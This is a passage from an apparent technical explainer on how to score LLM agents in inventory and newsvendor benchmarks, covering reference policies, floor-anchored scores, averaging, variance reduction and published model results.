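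They tested the formulas on shelf lives from 2 to 15 periods and 50 demand distributions. Each policy's score combined its average percentage gap with its average gap on the worst fifth of cases, so lower was better. The capped formula scored 46 per cent lower than the strongest of eight existing rules, a base-stock policy with age weights. The simpler formula scored 13 per cent higher than that rule but had only three constants to fit. The capped formula's lead was largest for goods with short shelf lives, where age matters most.

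These gaps are measured from the lowest-cost policy tested on each problem, which may be some way from optimal. The 46 per cent reduction applies to the gap, not to total cost. If a rule costs 2 per cent more than the best one tested, halving its gap saves 1 per cent. The results show which simple rule would make the better reference policy, but not its performance as a percentage of the optimum.

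### Proofs, approximations and learned policies

Some ordering rules have a proven limit on how far their cost can exceed the optimum. A *balancing policy* sets each order so that the expected cost of having too much stock roughly matches the expected cost of having too little. According to Chen and colleagues, one such policy never costs more than twice the optimum in lost-sales problems with goods that don't spoil, and related policies have worst-case guarantees for perishable goods.

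A guarantee on cost gives a weaker guarantee on profit. Suppose a seller with perfect foresight would earn $100, and the optimal policy earns $70 because it loses $30 to waste and missed sales. A policy guaranteed to lose at most twice as much could earn as little as $40, or 57 per cent of the optimum. If the optimal policy lost $50, the same guarantee would allow a profit of zero. Policies usually do better than their worst case. Even so, the rule with age weights outperformed all three balancing policies in the same tests, although its constants were fitted rather than derived from a proof.

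*Asymptotic optimality* results describe how a policy performs as some feature of the problem becomes very large. For goods with no lead time and oldest-first selling, researchers have proved that base-stock policies approach the optimum as shelf life or the number of customers grows. This fits the measurements, in which the leading simple rules generally differed less as shelf life increased. The proofs don't show how far base-stock policies are from the optimum when shelf life is short, as with strawberries that keep for three days.

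*Approximate dynamic programming* keeps the Bellman equation but replaces the table of values with a formula. Fathi and Lee write the cost of each state as a weighted sum of simpler functions and find the weights by linear programming. They then apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to the estimate, add the result to the set of functions, and repeat. If the linear program's constraints hold at every state, the estimated cost never exceeds the true minimum. A benchmark builder could then bracket the true minimum between this estimate and the cost of any rule a seller could follow.

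On a problem with a four-period life and a one-period lead time, Fathi and Lee's method converged within a few rounds, while versions with preset or random functions did not converge. For a ten-period life and a six-period lead time, they could enforce the constraints only on a sample of states and orders. The method met its stopping criterion in ten rounds, but the criterion measures error only at selected states. They point out that meeting it does not by itself mean the estimate is close to the true value everywhere. With sampling, the estimate is also no longer a guaranteed lower bound on cost.

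Another option is to train a neural network to place the orders. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues did this at Amazon for several classic problems, including perishable goods, in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025). A computer can replay past demand under any policy and calculate how a small change in the network would have changed profit, so training resembles curve fitting. They report that the trained policies matched or beat established benchmarks and heuristics. The network received only the history that a real business would have, not the demand distribution. Such a policy would be a closer reference for an LLM agent than a solver that knows the distribution, although the network learns from the records of many products before it places an order.

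Older work used simpler *near myopic* rules, which account for only a short time beyond the current period. *Near myopic heuristics for the Fixed-life Perishability Problem* (1993) applied a class of these rules to the problem that Nahmias and Fries had posed.

### When the denominator is a rule

A reference policy with the same information and actions as the optimal policy can match the optimal expected profit but never exceed it. Dividing an agent's profit by the reference policy's profit therefore gives a score at least as high as the true percentage of optimum, provided that the reference makes a profit. In the three-day soup problem, an agent that earns $11.00 scores 86 per cent against the optimum but 90 per cent against the best fixed-target rule. A perfect agent scores 105 per cent against that rule. The inflation is small here because the rule is close to optimal, but in a large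 simulation nobody knows how close the rule is.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a rule of this kind in October 2026. Each agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 Chinese yuan (CNY). The catalog had 1,372 products, which expired 30 or 90 days after reaching the warehouse. Orders took about three days to arrive, and sending someone to restock a machine cost 35 CNY a day. The demand model came from a real vending company's sales records, and the agents could not see its parameters.

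The rule estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, sets stock targets with the critical ratio, and restocks the machines every week. It chooses products based on past sales and adjusts prices through small trials. It uses only information the agents could also observe. The table gives each agent's average over three runs. The last column compares gains above the starting cash of 40,000 CNY, because the agents did not earn that money.

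| | Final net assets (CNY) | Gain (CNY) | Share of the rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 269,350 | 158% |
| Rule | 210,970 | 170,970 | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 108,430 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 93,920 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 63,040 | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 51,520 | 30% |

Four of the five agents fell below the rule on average, and none of their 12 runs beat it. All three of GPT-6.1 Sol's runs beat it, averaging 158 per cent of the rule's gain. If that average is close to Sol's expected result, the best possible gain is at least 269,350 CNY, and the rule earns at most 63 per cent of it. GLM-5.3-Flash, which earned 63 per cent of the rule's gain, would then have earned at most 40 per cent of the best possible gain.

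Sol's prices also earned about 30 CNY less per machine per day than the best prices that a search could find for the same stock, compared with a shortfall of about 4 CNY for the rule. Sol's assortment score, which measures expected gross profit, was 7 per cent below the best score possible from moving its existing product ranges between sites. The rule's shortfall on this measure was under 3 per cent.

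The weaker agents' mistakes were partly the ones that inventory theory addresses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted only 0.16 per cent of its stock by cost, about the same as the rule, but its machines were empty on a quarter of site-days, so it avoided overage but had a great deal of underage. In one run, Kimi K3 kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products. It bought 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although the warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units. A base-stock rule subtracts existing stock from its target before ordering, so it would have bought more only if the target exceeded that stock.

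*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, June 2026) also compared agents with a hand-written rule. The agents ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. This is not an inventory problem, because subscriptions aren't held as stock, but the same question arises about the score's denominator. The rule finished with $15.76 million, more than any of the 16 models made in the best of its three runs. Claude Fable 5 came closest with $12.63 million, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.31 million. Only one other model ended with more than it started with.

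The argument that a rule can't exceed the optimum does not fully apply here, because this rule had advantages over the agents. It used a table inside the simulator to always buy advertising on the most effective channel for its target customers. The agents could not see this table and had to work out which channels were effective from sales data. The researchers also tried 24 versions of the rule on the same random seed as the agents and reported the best one, so some of its $15.76 million may come from settings that happened to suit that seed. The result shows that a simple strategy could earn far more than the agents did, but it doesn't show that an agent without the table could have found that strategy.

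The same paper estimates that the highest attainable final cash is about $2.2 billion. Fable 5's best run reached 80 per cent of the rule's final cash but only 0.6 per cent of this estimate, and the rule reached 0.7 per cent. The estimate adds up the revenue from every customer group at the highest price each would support, subtracts costs, and multiplies by 0.49 to allow for delays, lost customers and difficult negotiations. It is not a computed optimum either, and the paper describes it as an approximate measure of headroom rather than a strategy that anyone has carried out. Other benchmarks use references with extra knowledge, such as the oracle in RetailBench (a simulated supermarket) or an upper bound computed with hindsight.

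## How scaling and sampling change the percentage

Even with an exact optimum, there are many ways to turn profits into a score. In the earlier high-margin example, the optimal order of 225 units has an expected profit of $1,012.50, compared with $900 for an agent that always orders the mean of 150. That agent's score can be anything from 94 per cent to zero:

| How the score is formed | Calculation | Score |
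|---|---|---|
| Profit plus $1,000 of starting cash, as a share of the optimum | 1,900 / 2,012.50 | 94% |
| Profit as a share of the optimum | 900 / 1,012.50 | 89% |
| The same after a fixed rent of $500 | 400 / 512.50 | 78% |
| Optimal mismatch cost divided by the agent's | 337.50 / 450 | 75% |
| Profit as a share of profit with perfect foresight | 900 / 1,350 | 67% |
| Gain over random ordering, as a share of the optimal gain | 150 / 262.50 | 57% |
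| Gain over ordering the mean, as a share of the optimal gain | 0 / 112.50 | 0% |

*Mismatch cost* is the expected profit lost relative to a seller with perfect foresight. The agent's mismatch cost is 33 per cent higher than the optimal policy's, so dividing the optimal cost by the agent's gives a score of 75 per cent.

### Fixed costs and starting cash

A rent that the seller pays whatever it orders lowers every policy's profit by the same amount, so it doesn't change the best order. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the general rule that optimal policies stay the same when a constant is added to every reward or every reward is multiplied by the same positive factor. But the rent changes the agent's share of optimal profit, because it takes a larger proportion of a small profit than of a large one. With a rent of $950, the agent loses $50 and the optimal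 policy earns $62.50, so the score is −80 per cent. With a rent of $1,012.50, the optimal policy earns nothing, so the score is undefined.

Benchmark builders therefore have to decide which fixed amounts to count. *BAGEN* (2026), which tests whether LLM agents are aware of their budgets, defines a theoretical maximum for a simulated company that supplies retailers. This maximum subtracts a fixed operating cost of $8,000 a week, and a second version adds back the company's final cash and the value of its leftover stock. The paper doesn't score agents against either version, but scoring the same run against both could give two different percentages.

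*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes a similar problem with scores in Atari games. One way to compare scores across games is to divide an agent's score by the average score of random play. In *Freeway*, random play scores close to zero, so agents with 10 to 20 points had normalized scores in the thousands. In *Asteroids*, no learning agent's normalized score exceeded 1.

Rent has no effect on mismatch cost, because it lowers the agent's profit and the profit of a seller with perfect foresight by the same amount. For both the high-margin and low-margin products, mismatch cost is $337.50 under the optimal policy and $450 when the agent orders the mean. The agent therefore scores 75 per cent on each, whereas its share of optimal profit was 89 per cent on the high-margin product and zero on the low-margin one.

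Cost ratios become unstable when demand is almost certain, because the optimal mismatch cost is then close to zero. Suppose demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 1, the price is $10 and a unit costs $4. An order of 105 earns 97 per cent of optimal profit, but its mismatch cost is about five times the optimum.

### Scores measured from a floor

A *floor policy* is a simple rule whose result counts as zero on the scale. The score is then

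(agent − floor) / (reference − floor)

where each term is a profit. If every profit x becomes ax + b, with a positive, then b cancels in the two subtractions and a cancels in the division. Rent, starting cash and the choice of currency therefore have no effect. The agent in the table scores 57 per cent against random ordering with or without the $500 rent.

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula for simulated robots, with random movement as the floor. Random movement scores about −289 on a running task and 19 on a hopping task, so a raw score of zero is better than random on the first task and worse on the second.

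The percentage depends heavily on the choice of floor. The same 150-unit order scores 89 per cent if the floor is ordering nothing, 57 per cent if it is random ordering and zero if it is ordering the mean. The worst possible result could also serve as the floor. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013) describes two conventions from numerical optimization, dividing the shortfall by the maximum and dividing it by the range from minimum to maximum.

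If orders cannot exceed 300 units, profit ranges from zero to $1,012.50 on the high-margin product and from −$900 to $112.50 on the low-margin one. The ranges are equally wide, and ordering the mean demand scores 89 per cent on each product. If the limit rises to 600 units, the worst low-margin profit falls to −$3,600, and the same order scores 97 per cent on that product. A rule that a seller might actually use gives the score a better floor, because its profit doesn't depend on the simulator's order limit.

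Floor-anchored scores become unreliable when the floor and the reference are nearly equal. In the earlier example with normal demand and a standard deviation of 20, ordering the mean earns $520.21 and the optimal order earns $522.73. An order of 130 earns 91 per cent of optimal profit, but with the mean order as the floor it scores about −1,830 per cent. Deb and Krishnan excluded one of their 50 simulated histories from the average because the floor exceeded the reference, and flagged three others where the gap was small.

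A tuned rule can do worse than the floor on average, and even an optimal policy can finish below it in an unlucky run. If the reference finishes $100 below the floor and the agent $50 below it, the formula gives the agent 50 per cent, although it did better than the reference. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) inverts the fraction in this case, which gives 200 per cent. An agent that finishes above the floor when the reference is below it still gets a negative score, even though it has beaten both policies.

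### Averaging over several problems

Suppose a benchmark consists of the high-margin and low-margin products, and three agents each order a fixed quantity of both. The optimal policy earns $1,125 in total.

| Order for both products | Total profit | Share of total optimum | Average of the two shares | Average after clipping at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | $675 | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| 150 | $900 | 80% | 44% | 44% |
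| 225 | $675 | 60% | −100% | 50% |

The agent that orders 150 makes the most money, but it ranks second by average share and last once the shares are clipped. The other two agents earn the same total, but their average shares are 178 points apart. The average gives each product equal weight, so a dollar lost on the low-margin product counts nine times as much as a dollar lost on the high-margin one.

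An arithmetic average of normalized scores counts every problem equally, whatever its size, so it doesn't measure how much of the available money an agent earned. InventoryBench, the benchmark in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, uses such an average for its headline score, according to *SabreAgent* (2026). *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) calls arithmetic averages of normalized quantities "always wrong", and observes that no shopkeeper would average the discounts on two items to work out their combined price. That is too strict for a benchmark whose builders want every problem to count equally.

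Every agent's score on a given problem must also use the same denominator. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives an example from computer hardware, where dividing each design's speed on several processor cores by its own speed on one core can rank the faster design lower. An inventory benchmark would have the same problem if it divided each agent's profit by the best profit possible at the prices that agent chose. An agent that chose poor prices would then be measured against a smaller profit, which is easier to match.

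*Clipping* replaces every negative score with zero. InventoryBench does this to stop a few instances with huge losses from dominating the average. But clipping gives a ruinous order the same score as no order, which favors risky policies. If a benchmark clipped every round of the low-margin product separately, the optimal order of 75 would average 156 per cent of the optimum. Ordering 150, which has an expected profit of zero, would average 225 per cent, because profits would count in full and losses would count as zero. InventoryBench clips the total for each instance, which covers about 50 weeks, so good and bad weeks can offset each other before clipping.

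Capping each round's score at 100 per cent causes the opposite error. On the high-margin product, the optimal policy earns 200 per cent of its expected profit when a round has at least 225 customers, which happens a quarter of the time. With the cap, the optimal policy would average only 61 per cent.

### How much luck a run contains

The calculations so far mostly use expected profit, but actual profit varies widely. With an order of 225, the result of one round of the high-margin product can range from a loss of $675 to a profit of $2,025. The standard deviation is about $893, or 88 per cent of expected profit. If demand is independent from round to round, the standard error of the average score over n rounds is 88/√n percentage points. For the low-margin product, the standard deviation is only $234, but this is 208 per cent of expected profit.

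| Rounds | Standard error, high margin (points) | Standard error, low margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23 | 54 |
| 20 | 20 | 47 |
| 100 | 9 | 21 |
| 310 | 5 | 12 |
| 1,730 | 2 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues' newsvendor task lasts 20 rounds, and the prompts in *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) go up to round 15. After 20 rounds of the high-margin product, an agent that ordered the optimal quantity every round would score below 80 or above 120 per cent nearly a third of the time. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points would take about 310 rounds. In low-margin problems, expected profit differs more between good and bad orders, but reaching the same precision takes over five times as many rounds.

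### Taking the luck out

In a single-period problem, the benchmark builder can score each order by its expected profit instead of its realized profit. An agent that orders 150 every time then scores exactly 89 per cent, whether it plays one round or a thousand. The score varies only when the agent changes its order. For example, an agent that always orders the previous round's demand averages 74 per cent, with a standard error of about 6.5 points over 20 rounds.

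When stock carries over, an order also affects later profit, but a dynamic program has already stored the values needed to account for this. The loss from an order is the best expected total profit from the current state minus the expected total profit if the seller places that order and then acts optimally. In the two-day soup problem, ordering 1 tub instead of 2 on the first day has a loss of $1.78, regardless of how many customers come. The sum of these losses, averaged over demand, equals the agent's shortfall from the optimum.

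Without an exact solution, a benchmark can still give the agent and the reference policy the same demand. Simulation researchers call this method *common random numbers*. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) describes it as probably the most common way to reduce variance in simulations, and cites work on its use in production planning and inventory. For n paired runs, the variance of the average difference between two policies is

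(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two policies' profits and ρ is the correlation between them.

Suppose we compare orders of 225 and 150 on the high-margin product over 20 rounds. The true difference is 11 points. With separate demand draws, the standard error of the difference is about 24 points. With the same draws it is about 9, because a busy day helps both policies and ρ is 0.94. Sharing the draws reduces the standard error as much as running about seven times as many rounds with separate draws.

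*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) applies the method to a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. Using the same 22 seeds for both versions made the confidence interval for the effect on output per person about ten times narrower under one of the policy objectives. Sharma warns that pairing increases the variance if the two versions' results are negatively correlated. This seems unlikely in an inventory problem, since high demand usually helps every seller.

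Two runs with the same seed can have different demand if the simulator generates random numbers as it needs them, because one extra action by the agent can change every later draw. Deb and Krishnan avoid this by fixing all 26 weeks of hidden events and noisy readings before the agent starts. If an agent sets prices, only the random part of demand can be fixed in advance.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that pairing applies to two models at a time, so a leaderboard can't adopt it directly. Every model can instead be paired with the same reference policy. For an agent that orders 150, dividing its total by the optimal policy's total on the same 20 rounds cuts the standard error from about 13 points to 7. An agent that makes the optimal order every time scores exactly 100 per cent.

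The model's own answers still vary randomly when demand is shared. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though each score was an average over all 500 tasks. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model give the same answer every time.

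Repeated runs on one demand sequence average out only the model's randomness, while runs on new sequences also average out the luck in demand. For a fixed number of runs, new sequences therefore usually give a more precise average. A single run per model, as in Vyas's lemonade stand, gives no estimate of either source of variation.

### Testing one forecast at many costs

An agent can also be lucky in the costs it faces. A model that wrongly believed demand would always be 225 would order 225 at any cost, scoring 100 per cent on the high-margin product and −300 per cent on the low-margin one. *LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the role of such lucky guesses by testing the same forecast at many costs. A language model supplies a probability distribution, a solver finds the best decision for it, and the score measures how good that decision is under the real distribution.

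In the newsvendor problem, a missed sale costs q and a leftover costs 1 − q, so q is the critical ratio. The score is the lowest possible expected mismatch cost divided by the expected mismatch cost of the model-based order, so it is a ratio of costs, not profits. The reported results are the score's average for q between 0.01 and 0.99 and its worst value for any q between 0 and 1.

Finding the worst value takes only a short search. Each product's real distribution is a fixed number of equally likely demands, so the best order changes only at certain values of q. The same is true of the forecast once it is also a list of equally likely demands. Between these values, both orders stay the same and the ratio either rises or falls throughout, so the minimum must be at one of these values. If several orders are equally good under the forecast, the method uses the one that does worst under the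 real distribution.

The test used 30 weeks of sales for each of 300 trouser products from the clothing retailer H&M. Each model received a product's description, plus descriptions and demand statistics for 100 others, and predicted the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The baseline used the combined demand of all 300 products as the forecast for each one.

Averaged over critical ratios, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3 all performed about as well as the baseline, but their worst-case scores were substantially better. One possible reason is that the baseline forecasts the same demand for a slow seller as for a bestseller, which can be very expensive at some critical ratios.

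The paper shows these newsvendor scores only in a chart, but it gives figures for a similar pricing test, scored as a share of optimal profit. That test used customers' auction bids for six kinds of cocoa liquor in the Philippines. With unit costs of up to 32 pesos, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across four models and eight ways of prompting. A uniform guess scored 0.58, and a sample of 20 real customers scored 0.84.

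The range of costs also affected which forecast looked better on average. The table compares GPT-4o, prompted to simulate one customer at a time, with the uniform guess.

| Range of unit costs (pesos) | GPT-4o | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 32 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0 to 66 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

At high costs there is little profit, and Baek and colleagues note that earning any of it requires a very precise price. GPT-4o had the same forecast in all three rows but went from well ahead of the uniform guess to slightly behind it.

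In the newsvendor test, a model's perfect prediction of the mean and standard deviation could still lead to a poor order, because real demand may not be normally distributed. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves that in the profit version of the problem, for any percentage, however small, there are two demand distributions with matching moments (summary statistics such as the mean and variance) for which no single ordering rule earns that percentage of the optimal profit under both.

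## Results when the agent is given the whole problem

An agent that is told the costs and the demand distribution has the information it needs to find the optimal policy, so it is fair to compare its expected profit with the optimum. In newsvendor experiments, language models from 2025 and earlier were often far from the optimum, although one study found them close to it. More recent models that write ordering code have matched exact optima on harder problems.

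### How people order

The first experiment in Schweitzer and Cachon's 2000 paper used almost the same high-margin and low-margin products as the earlier $12 example, with prices in francs and optimal orders of 225 and 75. *Large Language Newsvendor* quotes average human orders of 177 and 134. Each average lies between its product's optimal order and the mean demand of about 150, a pattern called the *pull-to-center effect*.

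The average orders missed the optimum by similar amounts, 48 and 59 units. By the earlier formula for uniform demand, however, an order of 177 earns 95 per cent of optimal profit on the high-margin product, while an order of 134 earns only 38 per cent on the low-margin one. If people's orders varied, their average shares of optimal profit must have been lower, because the loss grows with the square of each error. A standard deviation of 40 units would lower the shares by another 3 percentage points at high margin and 28 at low margin.

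### Three models on the same products

*Large Language Newsvendor* tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the much smaller LLaMA-8B on these two products. Each model ordered for 15 rounds and was told the demand and its profit after every round. The researchers repeated each condition ten times with different demand sequences and varied which product came first. The prompt stated the price, cost and demand distribution, and told the model to maximize profit and explain its decision.

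The paper reports average orders and their distance from the optimum. It also defines a profit measure, optimal profit divided by the model's profit, but gives only its trend over the rounds. The shares of optimal profit below, which are the inverse of that ratio, are therefore calculated from the average orders. Like the human figures, they are upper limits.

| | Order at cost 3 (optimum 225) | Share of optimum | Order at cost 9 (optimum 75) | Share of optimum |
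|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 96% | 175 | −79% |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 95% | 169 | −57% |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 88% | 158 | −24% |
| People | 177 | 95% | 134 | 38% |

At high margin, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about as well as people. At low margin, all three models ordered so much that they would lose money on average, with GPT-4 losing at least 88 francs a round. The pull-to-center effect can't fully explain this, because it should move orders from 75 toward 150 but not beyond, and all three models ordered more than 150.

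GPT-4 hardly responded to the cost. Tripling the cost should have reduced its order by 150 units, but reduced it by only 7. GPT-4 also responded too little when demand was normally distributed, with a mean of 150.5 and a standard deviation of about 50. It ordered 181 units of the high-margin product, against an optimum of 184, and 176 units of the low-margin product, against an optimum of 117. The high-margin order earns over 99.9 per cent of optimal profit, and the low-margin order about 41 per cent. GPT-4 would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark with only the high-margin product.

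The paper reports that GPT-4's low-margin error was 70 per cent larger than the human one (100 units against 59), but this comparison seems to mix different groups. The models' averages cover both product sequences, while the human averages match the paper's anchoring scores only for people who started with the high-margin product. The anchoring score for people who started with the low-margin product implies that they ordered about 170 units of it, almost the same as GPT-4's 172 in that sequence. GPT-4 therefore did much worse than people when the high-margin product came first, and about as badly when the low-margin product came first.

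### What happened when the prompt included the formula

A second experiment added the critical-ratio formula to the prompt. The paper reports how each model's error changed over the rounds of this experiment, but not how large it was. GPT-4o's error stayed almost constant, and the paper says the model adopted the optimal order immediately. GPT-4's error on the low-margin product grew by about 1.2 units a round under uniform demand.

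GPT-4 explained one of its low-margin orders by writing, "The formula suggests an order of 225, but I adjust to 210". The optimum is 75 for the low-margin product and 225 for the high-margin one. If the paper labeled the remark correctly, GPT-4 misapplied the formula, and its adjustment moved the order slightly closer to the optimum. The paper instead cites the remark as a case of GPT-4 knowing the right answer and departing from it out of habit.

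A third experiment also supplied the formula but moved demand to between 901 and 1,200 units, so any order in this range would make a profit. GPT-4o's average orders were within about 0.1 per cent of the optimum and GPT-4's within 1.4 per cent. LLaMA-8B ordered 1,002 units of the high-margin product under uniform demand, against an optimum of 1,125. This error of 123 units was larger than its 77-unit error in the first experiment, but the order earns 97 per cent of optimal profit because the first 900 units are certain to sell.

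The paper concludes that the biases persist even when the models are given the formula, and that they come from the models' architecture. Its results support the claim of persistence for LLaMA-8B and partly for GPT-4, but GPT-4o's bias almost disappeared. The claim about architecture is hard to test with three models that also differ in size and training.

### Anchoring and framing in AIM-Bench

Zhao and colleagues measured the pull toward mean demand directly in the 20-round newsvendor task of AIM-Bench. They describe an order as

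q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ)

where μ is mean demand, q* is the optimal order and α is the *anchoring factor*. An agent with α = 0 orders the optimum, and one with α = 1 orders the mean.

They report anchoring factors but no shares of profit. If the high-margin product is the same as in the earlier $12 example, an anchoring factor of α implies an order 75α units below the optimum of 225, which earns 1 − (α/3)² of optimal profit. GPT-4.1's factor of 0.405 implies an order of 195 units and 98 per cent of optimal profit. GPT-4o's factor of 1 implies 150 units and 89 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's factor of 1.375 implies 122 units, which is below the mean, and 79 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring.

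A prompt meant to encourage slower, more reflective reasoning reduced the factor for Qwen-2.5-72B from 0.70 to 0.255. This raises the implied share only from 95 to 99 per cent on the high-margin product, but the same change would raise it from 51 to 93 per cent on the low-margin product.

Asking the models to minimize lost profit instead of maximizing profit made little difference. Qwen's factor was 0.74 with the first wording and 0.70 with the second, and GPT-4o's were 1 and 0.925. Earlier research had found that GPT preferred certainty when choosing between gains and risk when choosing between losses. Zhao and colleagues found no such reversal.

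The two studies disagree about *demand chasing*, which means moving each order toward the previous round's demand. Zhao and colleagues measured the correlation between each order and the previous demand, and found less chasing in the agents than in people. *Large Language Newsvendor* counted how often orders moved toward the previous demand, and found more. Under uniform demand, GPT-4o's orders moved that way after 83 to 100 per cent of the largest forecast errors, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people, who usually left their orders unchanged.

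Counting movements can exaggerate chasing because it compares both the demand and the new order with the same old order. After an unusually low order, both are likely to be higher, even if the agent ignores demand.

AIM-Bench also has a multi-period task with random delivery times, where unmet demand carries over to the next delivery. For this task, the benchmark calculates each optimal order in hindsight, once demand and delivery dates are known, so an agent could miss the optimum without making a mistake.

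Zhao and colleagues argue that distance from the optimal orders separates models better than outcomes do. GPT-4.1 and Qwen both ran out of stock in about a quarter of periods, but their distances were 467 and 608. Average cost, however, also separated them, at 332 and 649. Distance can also be misleading because it penalizes a surplus unit and a missing unit equally. The paper describes DeepSeek-V3 as closer to the optimal orders than Qwen, but DeepSeek-V3 had a higher average cost, at 794.

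### Agents that ordered close to the optimum

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) found something quite different in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, which tested whether language models could stand in for human subjects in economics experiments. They created 40 agents with each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave every agent the demographic profile of a real person. The agents placed orders for 30 rounds, with demand uniform between 0 and 300 and the price and cost changing between rounds.

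Without further guidance, the agents' orders stayed close to the optimum and varied little, while people's orders varied widely. Feng and colleagues show this in a chart without exact figures, so the share of profit can't be calculated. Under the earlier formula, though, it is at least 99 per cent for any order within 10 per cent of the optimum.

All three studies tested GPT-4o. Without the formula, it ordered far from the optimum in two and close to it in the third. Differences between the prompts may partly explain this. *Large Language Newsvendor* asked for an explanation and reminded the model to consider the costs of ordering too much and too little. Feng and colleagues asked only for a whole number, and their changing prices and costs may have drawn attention to the margin. None of the studies tested these differences separately.

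It is also unclear whether the agents in the third study were told the demand distribution. The printed prompt calls the distribution known but doesn't name it, and limits orders to between 0 and 300. Feng and colleagues say that agents received complete instructions, which may have included the distribution. If they didn't, an agent could still have guessed it correctly by assuming that demand was uniform over the permitted order range.

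The agents ordered less when told to be risk-averse and more when told to be risk-seeking, so the risk-neutral optimum would not be a fair benchmark for these orders.

The models in these three studies are now old, so their errors are weak evidence of how current models would order. The studies are more useful for showing how much a score can depend on the prompt and the margin.

### Models that write ordering code

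Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, tested newer models on standard operations research (OR) problems, including inventory control. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, released between November 2025 and July 2026. They wrote code that places orders, rather than placing orders themselves.

The experiment has two levels. At level 1, the model receives one problem with all its numbers and writes an ordering policy for it. At level 2, the model receives a description of a class of problems, with only broad ranges for the numbers. It must write a program that produces a policy for any problem in the class, ideally within 30 seconds. Baek also describes, but did not test, a level 0 in which the model chooses every order itself, as an LLM agent does.

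For the inventory problems, each model could use up to an hour of computing time in a Python sandbox, spread over at most 50 runs. The sandbox had standard numerical libraries but no specialized optimization software. The prompt did not suggest a method, and the finished code could not call a language model.

Six of the problems are small enough to solve exactly by dynamic programming. In each, a shop sells a product that does not spoil, orders take two to four periods to arrive, and sales are lost when the shelf is empty. Demand averages 5 units a period. Each leftover unit costs 1 a period, and each lost sale costs 4 or 9. The goal is to minimize the long-run average cost.

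At level 1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 all came within 0.07 per cent of the optimal cost on every problem. The table shows the level 2 results and GPT-5.1's results at both levels. Each figure after the optimal cost is the percentage by which the policy's cost exceeded the optimum.

| Lead time | Penalty | Optimal cost | GPT-5.6 Sol, level 2 | Claude Fable 5, level 2 | GPT-5.4, level 2 | GPT-5.1, level 1 | GPT-5.1, level 2 |
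|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.395 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.70 | 0.02 | 40.04 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.094 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 2.85 | 0.07 | 79.01 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.599 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.34 | 8.18 | 33.91 |
| 3 | 9 | 6.531 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 2.93 | 5.10 | 36.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.729 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 30.40 |
| 4 | 9 | 6.836 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 37.60 |

The small negative figures arise because Baek estimated the cost of the models' policies by simulation, which has some random error.

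These gaps are in cost, and they can be much smaller as shares of profit. Suppose the penalty is 9 and equals the profit lost on a missed sale. A shop that met all demand without holding leftovers would then earn 45 a period. With a lead time of two periods, the optimal policy earns 38.91 and GPT-5.1's level 2 policy earns 34.09. GPT-5.1's cost is 79 per cent above the optimum, but it earns 88 per cent of the optimal profit.

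In another six problems with exact solutions, the shop chooses between two suppliers. The regular supplier charges 100 a unit and delivers after two to four periods, while the fast one charges 105 or 110 and delivers immediately. Unmet demand is backlogged. Claude Fable 5 matched the optimum on all six problems at both levels. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same except for a gap of 0.16 per cent on one problem at level 2. GPT-5.1's gaps at level 2 were between 0.55 and 0.96 per cent.

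The gaps in this group look small partly because the total cost includes buying the stock. Demand averages 2 units a period and each unit costs at least 100, so every policy must spend at least 200 a period on average. On the problem where GPT-5.1's gap was 0.96 per cent, the optimal cost was 220.58. GPT-5.1's cost was 2.12 higher, which is about 10 per cent of the 20.58 that remains after subtracting the unavoidable 200.

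### Negative gaps where the optimum is unknown

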